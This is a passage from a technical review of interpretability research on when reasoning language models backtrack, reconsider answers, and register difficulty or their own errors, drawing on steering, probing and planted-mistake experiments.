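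Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Their controls support the claim about timing. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced that figure to 20–28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28% in the larger pair and, in the smaller pair, left the hybrid model worse than its base model.

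This is good evidence of conditional use, but it doesn't show what triggers that use, because the reasoning model supplied the timing. The hybrid also has an advantage that no model has on its own, since each disagreement is a hint that a stronger model would not write what the base model was about to write.

### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for what comes just before backtracking in a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 10 activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, then subtracted the average over the reasoning text in general to get a direction. They did this for both the distilled model and the base model, using the same text, and got similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

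Adding either direction made the distilled model backtrack more but had no such effect on the base model. The base model therefore already represents something that fine-tuning later connected to backtracking. The base model's direction probably represents something more abstract than words like "wait", because it doesn't simply raise their probability.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested this pair of models, and their hybrid closed almost none of the gap. That fits Ward and colleagues' finding, since a steering vector can't trigger a response that the base model has never learned.

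There is little evidence that the direction means "something is wrong here". It is active across much of the text, sometimes when the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it predicts backtracking poorly. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together. They also noticed that adding random noise to the activations made the model write "Wait" more often, which could be a response to disrupted computation, but they didn't investigate this.

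Other work suggests that parts of the mechanism are separable. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Some of these features lead the model to start again, and others lead it to double-check. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a single arithmetic puzzle and could stop it from verifying its answers by disabling as few as three attention heads.

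### Signals of difficulty

A model might reason for longer because it detects that a question is hard. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that linear probes can predict human difficulty ratings from the activations of 60 models. Such a signal can affect length, since steering one small maths model towards "harder" made its answers longer and less accurate, while steering it towards "easier" made them shorter and more accurate.

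However, difficulty is a property of the question, so, like the familiarity of a name, it can be used to predict failure before the model attempts an answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) concludes that the length of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning follows human ratings of difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failing. These two explanations are hard to separate, because longer outputs also went with lower success. The direction in the activations from which difficulty can be read may also not be the one that matters during reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), removing that direction did not remove the difficulty-linked pattern in how activations change as the model reasons.

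### Signals of error

Models carry information about whether their attempts are succeeding, but they use it poorly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on models' activations to predict whether each intermediate answer in a chain of thought was correct. The probes did well on maths, and much better on a reasoning model than on its ordinary counterpart. Ending the reasoning once the probe was confident that an answer was correct saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, so the models had often kept reasoning after reaching an answer that could be identified as correct from their activations.

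*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar signal in Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary chat model. After the first step of reasoning, a probe rated a wrong attempt as more likely to be wrong than a right one 79% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words did so 59% of the time. When asked for its confidence, the model gave an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones.

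Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Subtracting the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the model and the strength of the subtraction. Blending in activations from a correct attempt could reduce accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but the experiments tested only whether it can repair errors. The signal could still cause the model to start a second attempt, which is all a fallback needs it to do.

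In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues give the best evidence that an error signal affects a model's behavior. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one next 97% of the time, compared with 27% when it had accepted the wrong answer.

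Kumaran and colleagues then corrupted the answer inside the model. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the activations at one position, the line break just after the answer, brought it back to 0.89. The model computes those activations before it reaches the request to check the answer, so it evaluates its answers whether or not anybody asks, although the experiment did include that request. They only hypothesise that reasoning models have learned to backtrack in response to this signal.

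### Planted mistakes and planted doubt

Inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning changes the default's result without changing the question, much as overwriting the ear score did in the cat example. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 and let the models continue. Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 42.7% of school maths problems and 81.9% of MATH-500 problems. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also describes models that abruptly reject altered text and return to the problem.

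Three distilled R1 models behaved differently. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of the school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the chain of thought ended with a wrong result but the model still gave the right answer. This also happened when Phan and colleagues hid the question, which counts against the idea that the model ignored its reasoning and solved the problem from scratch.

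To find what drives these silent corrections, the researchers averaged the model's activations as it wrote its final answer. They subtracted the average for normal runs from the average for runs that had recovered, and called the difference a critique vector. On school maths problems with planted mistakes, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a failure signal causes corrections in a reasoning model.

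Without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model ended its reasoning with a wrong result on 17.5% of the school maths problems. It corrected the result in its final answer on 1.9% of the problems, or about one in nine of those mistakes. These figures leave out mistakes it had already corrected while reasoning. A planted error is easy to spot on a problem the model can solve, but a model's own mistake may come from a weakness that also affects the check, just as GPT-2's backup heads seem to rely on the same earlier heads that caused the name movers' errors.

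*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested four ordinary chat models that stated their confidence after every step of a maths problem. At their first mistake, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Replacing the stated confidence with 10% led the models to correct the mistake more often than replacing it with 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. But the same edit after a correct step lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points. These models can respond to low stated confidence, but they don't reliably report it when they make a mistake.

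Because models correct some errors silently, counting words like "wait" misses some of the reconsidering, and text length is an imperfect measure of slow computation.

### Reconsidering answers that are already right

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that eight reasoning models with up to 685 billion parameters rarely changed their answers when they reconsidered them, which suggests that failure is not the usual trigger for reconsidering. The researchers located every point at which a model reached a possible answer and examined what it did next. More than 90% of the later reasoning confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easier problems.

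Much of the rechecking looks like a routine that begins once an answer appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "wait" tends to introduce a new idea before the probability of the answer jumps, and a double-check afterward. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found more than one "wait" in 96% of responses. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes models generating expressions of doubt without concrete evidence of a mistake.

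Real changes of approach may be rarer. In the small models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained, about 6.3% of solutions contained one. These solutions were typically less accurate than the rest, and the changes did not become more common with training. When the researchers made a model reconsider answers it had been uncertain about, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 percentage points. The models would have benefited from a fallback triggered by uncertainty, but this training had not given them a reliable one.

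Uncertainty is somewhat connected with reflection. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of a distilled Llama model's next-token predictions, which is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly over possible tokens. Entropy averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in those before other steps. The two distributions overlap a great deal. If both are roughly bell-shaped, a random step from the first group would have higher entropy than one from the second about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection.

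Yan and colleagues also suppressed reflection by steering against it. In a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this cut the tokens used on school maths by 43.2% and accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On MATH-500, the same steering cut tokens by 32.2% and accuracy by 2.2 points. The model reflected on both sets of problems, but reflection barely affected accuracy on the easy school problems and improved it somewhat on the harder MATH-500 ones.
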